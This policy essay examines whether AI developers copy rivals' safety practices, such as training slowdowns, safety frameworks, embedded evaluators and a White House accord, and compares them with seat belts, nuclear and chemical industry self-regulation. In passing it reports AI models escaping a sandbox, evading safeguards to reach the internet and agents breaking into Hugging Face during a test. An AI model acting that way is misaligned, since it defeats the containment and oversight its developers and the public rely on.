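The disclosure addresses the problem of hidden capabilities, since OpenAI included a model it had not released. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), Mowshowitz called on Anthropic and Google to publish their losses too. He also noted that a cap on losses would be difficult to use because companies process text differently, which makes their losses hard to compare, and because losses don't reflect anything done after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite almost three years of progress between them, so a cap would hardly have slowed that progress.

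The losses also suggest that OpenAI was speeding up. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that, across 13 models, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Some of this acceleration could be an artefact of a small test set. The faster trend also began in February, months before Amodei called for pacing, so it provides little evidence of how OpenAI responded to him.

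OpenAI had slowed down before Anthropic did. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs*, also described a slowdown in releases. Lotz dates a training delay at OpenAI to September, after an internal model got around safeguards to reach the internet. Before Amodei's essay appeared, Pachocki (2026) had also devoted a section of *An Alien Mind*, published on 6 September, to pacing the use of AI to improve AI.

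Reuters reported later that month that OpenAI had shelved a model planned for October because it fell short in the company's own alignment tests. OpenAI released a later model in November. In each of these cases the company was reacting to a fault in its own systems, so a future delay at OpenAI would not by itself show that Anthropic's example had worked. The timing would also have to fit, and OpenAI would have to have no such fault to fix.

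### The cost of staying ahead

Shaya Zarkesh argued in a letter that Anthropic's need to stay ahead sped up the race and damaged cooperation between companies. Mowshowitz similarly argues that by racing towards superintelligence to raise standards, Anthropic leads others to race too. Amodei admits this tension but argues that Anthropic's record, including the revenue and the lead it has given up, validates the strategy overall.

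Fudenberg and Koh's model gives some support to the charge about cooperation. In the model, joint pacing happens only if the leader lets the follower catch up, so a leader determined to keep its advantage never reaches joint pacing. The November delay is a step toward letting rivals catch up, because it gives up six weeks of a lead that Amodei measures in months.

China complicates any slowdown among American companies. Amodei rejects a full stop partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he says the American lead is rarely more than six to 12 months. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Because that is far longer than the American lead, he thinks it would probably require an international agreement. Lifland would pause AI research as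 soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious, and resume it slowly if negotiations failed. This plan also relies on a rival responding to the side that slows first, but here the rival is a government.

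## Whether rivals copy safety practices, in AI and in other industries

Publishing a policy hurts a company's business much less than delaying a model, so rivals should be more willing to follow Anthropic's example on policies. Among these policies, safety frameworks have the longest record. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. It sorted models by how dangerous they could be and set precautions for each level. OpenAI followed with a beta version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024. Meta published its Frontier AI Framework on 3 February 2025.

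OpenAI certainly knew about Anthropic's policy. Its October 2023 paper for the British government's AI Safety Summit explained why it preferred the name "risk-informed development" to "responsible scaling". But the government had asked leading companies to set out their safety policies before the summit, and METR, then called ARC Evals, was promoting the same idea to developers. OpenAI might have published something similar without Anthropic, though perhaps later.

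Government deadlines explain the later dates better than competition does. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies, including Meta, promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Google DeepMind published its framework four days before the Seoul summit, and Meta published its own a week before the Paris summit. Anthropic may still deserve some credit, because the Seoul commitments, like its policy, called for companies to set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and decide in advance what to do on reaching them. If so, its example reached Meta mainly through governments, rather than through the recruits and customers that Amodei emphasizes.

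Rivals copied the form of safety frameworks more fully than the content. Meta's first framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons but left out the danger of a model acting beyond human control. Rivals may also copy loopholes. Anthropic's October 2024 version let the company lower its safeguards if another developer had passed the same threshold without equivalent safeguards, and OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025.

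Adler points out that Meta took 17 months to follow Anthropic, which he considers slow for a race. His larger objection is that some developers never follow. Competition can push companies to be safer, but it can't ensure that every developer acts safely, and one careless developer may be enough to cause a disaster. He therefore wants minimum standards for every relevant developer.

Lawmakers have since supplied part of that minimum. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The European Union's July 2025 code of practice also calls for a framework. Signing the code is voluntary and gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Meta declined to sign, but it must still comply with SB 53. However, SB 53 lets each company decide most of what its framework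 promises.

### Embedded evaluators

Promises spread much faster after Anthropic pledged on 12 September 2026 to admit embedded evaluators. They would work there permanently, with the same access as the company's own risk-assessment teams, and could publish without its editorial control (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). Altman and Musk gave their public support the same day (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). Altman also called the evaluator proposal a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow suit (ABC News, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*).

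Altman's reply is better evidence of direct influence than anything in the history of safety frameworks, because he was answering a specific proposal on the day it appeared. But he had other reasons to act. During a test in July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) links his promise to both the alarm over that attack and Anthropic's announcement. Coxon had also just resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, and politicians in Washington were discussing urgent regulation.

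The value of an embedded evaluator depends on what the company lets it see. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which calls for evaluators to have the same access as a company's highly privileged employees and to keep full editorial control. Companies could redact only for a limited time, and only to protect a few interests such as security and intellectual property.

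OpenAI soon set out its own terms. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported on 22 September that the company wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as partners. The table compares Anthropic's pledge with the terms in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

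| | Anthropic's pledge | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Length** | Permanent | Four months | Six weeks |
| **Access** | Same as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems | A handful of models and selected internal tests |
| **Publication** | No editorial control by Anthropic | OpenAI may request redaction of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request redaction of non-public information; no results on internal-only models |

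Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

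The pilots still go well beyond testing finished models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes a plan for METR to search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) for misbehaviour that the company's own tests may have missed. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and will report which of its requests for access the company refused. Transluce's unredacted findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

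Anthropic's column in the table shows what it promised, which may differ from what its evaluators get. METR had begun to receive employee-like access by 15 October and will publish its results, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Accenture, a consulting company that also evaluates Anthropic, is less independent. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) reports that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. They had already set up a joint business group in December 2025 to bring Claude to corporate customers. The signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum letter want evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess, a condition Accenture does not seem to meet.

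### The White House Accord

The US government introduced a weaker standard between Anthropic's pledge and OpenAI's pilots. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to evaluate the auditor's reports, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). President Trump called the agreement "morally binding". *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reported that he also expected the companies to be "policing each other".

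Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that in December each signatory agreed to hire an auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards for its technical controls by 31 January 2027. The promises remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The Accord covers more companies than Anthropic could have persuaded by example in 17 days, but it does not require companies to give external auditors anything close to an employee's access. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented its November pilots as fulfilling the Accord and did not mention Altman's earlier promise. The Accord may therefore have given OpenAI an easier standard to meet than Anthropic's.

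### A free patent and a refused one

In 1959 Volvo began selling cars with a three-point seat belt, which its engineer Nils Bohlin had designed to hold the chest as well as the hips. Volvo patented the design but let other carmakers use it without charge. They still had to pay for the belts themselves, and American companies mostly kept to lap belts. From January 1968 a federal standard required shoulder belts for the outer front seats of most new cars. American manufacturers at first met it with separate lap and shoulder belts, and they didn't have to join the two until the 1974 models.

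Most drivers then ignored the belts. About 14 per cent of Americans wore one in 1983, before any state required it. New York passed the first such law in 1984, other states followed, and use reached 42 per cent by 1987 and about 90 per cent in recent years. *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (Kahane, 2015), a study for the US road safety agency, estimated that seat belts of all kinds saved about 330,000 American lives between 1960 and 2012. Volvo's free patent let every carmaker use a good design, but lawmakers put shoulder belts in most cars and got most people to wear them.

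Makers of table saws rejected a safety device they could have licensed. Stephen Gass, a patent lawyer, invented a brake that puts a small electrical signal on the blade and detects the change when a finger touches it. A spring then drives a block of aluminium into the teeth and stops the blade in about five milliseconds, so the finger is usually only nicked. From 2000 Gass offered the brake to the main manufacturers, who objected to the royalty, the cost of redesigning cheap saws and the risk of false alarms.

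Gass suspected that rivals also feared lawsuits, because once one company sold saws with a brake, injured users could argue in court that saws without one were defective. In 2010 a jury did award $1.5 million to Carlos Osorio, who had injured his hand on a Ryobi saw that lacked such a brake. A company that raises its own safety standard can thus increase its rivals' legal risk. That should push them to copy it, but it also gives them a reason to keep the new standard from being widely adopted.

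Gass's company, SawStop, began selling its own saws in 2004 and found plenty of buyers. When Bosch introduced a saw with a similar system, SawStop used its patents to persuade the US International Trade Commission to bar imports of the Bosch saw in 2017. Gass had asked the Consumer Product Safety Commission in 2003 to require such protection on every table saw. The commission estimated that 30,800 people needed emergency treatment for blade injuries in 2015. It proposed a rule in 2017 and a revised one in 2023 but has adopted neither, so companies can still sell table saws in the United States without the brake.

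### Two industries after an accident

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The American industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, a set of codes on pollution, safety and dealing with the public. From 1988 every member had to sign up. Outsiders did not inspect members, and there were no explicit penalties for ignoring the codes.

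King and Lenox (2000) tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. They used the US government's register of toxic emissions to follow 3,606 plants belonging to 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by how poisonous it was and compared each plant with others of its size and industry. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members, and members improved more slowly than non-members.

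The comparison doesn't show what members would have done without Responsible Care, since companies that join may differ in other ways. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to correct for this in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 per cent. Most likely, weak performers benefited from the programme's reputation without doing the work it required. In the 2000s the association began to require certification by outside auditors.

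The nuclear industry built stronger checks. American operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. They feared that another accident at any plant would turn the public and the regulator against them all. *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees's (1994) study of INPO, takes its title from this dependence. Federal law also requires every operator to contribute if the damage from an accident exceeds the plant's own insurance.

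INPO sends teams that include staff from other operators to inspect each plant about every two years. It grades the plants and discusses the grades privately with the industry's chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant has to face his peers. The industry's own insurer charges more for plants with poor grades, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can close plants. Rees describes how INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. The commission shut it in 1987 after learning that operators slept on duty. INPO then took its complaints to the owner's board, and the top executives soon left.

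At a typical American reactor, automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven a year in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) doesn't deserve all the credit, because federal rules also became stricter and operators gained experience.

### Four conditions for copying

| | Cheap to copy? | Can buyers see the difference? | Does one company's accident hurt all? | Who can punish? |
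|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Seat belt** | Fairly | Yes | Little | Government |
| **Table-saw brake** | No | Yes | Little | Courts, occasionally |
| **Responsible Care** | To join, yes; to clean up, no | Hardly | Yes | Nobody, at first |
| **INPO** | No | No | Yes | Insurer and regulator |

The seat belt and INPO succeeded, and in both cases someone could punish companies that fell short. No other condition distinguishes them from the two failures. Buyers could see the saw brake, and Bhopal hurt every chemical company, but neither condition was enough. Four hand-picked cases can't prove a rule, but they make it doubtful that one company's example is enough to get rivals to copy a safety practice fully when copying is expensive.

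Some safety practices are easier for AI companies to copy than others. Adopting a framework is easy, but an embedded evaluator may see trade secrets and publish embarrassing findings, which helps explain why OpenAI's promise had narrowed by the time it became a contract. Published safety techniques are the closest equivalent to Volvo's free seat belt patent. But a seat belt stays in the car once fitted, whereas an AI company has to decide again with each new model how much effort to put into safety.

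Buyers can hardly judge a model's safety, as Askell and colleagues argue, but reports by embedded evaluators could help them if evaluators examined every company in similar ways and companies redacted little. INPO instead kept its grades confidential, which made operators franker with inspectors. It could keep them confidential because the insurer and the regulator could act without public pressure.

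When one AI company has an accident, the others share some of the blame. Amodei urged every frontier company to act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it, and the pledges that September resemble the chemical industry's response to Bhopal. But nuclear operators had more reason to help each other, because most sold electricity in separate territories. An AI company can win customers from a rival that has an accident, and no law makes it help pay for the damage, as nuclear operators must.

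The main thing AI companies lack is enforcement like INPO's. The Accord has no penalties, and a $1 million penalty under SB 53 is small for a company that spends billions on training. The EU's fines are a far more serious threat, because developers of general-purpose models that break the AI Act can be fined up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover. Embedded evaluators can find and report a problem, as INPO's inspectors did at Peach Bottom, but the plant's owner changed course only after a regulator had shut the plant down.

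Even with a strong regulator, INPO would be hard to reproduce in AI. *Deep Water* (2011), the presidential commission's report on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, recommended a similar institute for offshore drilling, but noted that oil companies compete more than nuclear operators and guard their technology more closely. The same is true of AI companies, and some of their strongest competitors are in China, beyond the reach of American inspectors. INPO's inspectors also knew what a well-run reactor looked like, but Anthropic acknowledges that embedded evaluators have no agreed standards even for what information they should see.
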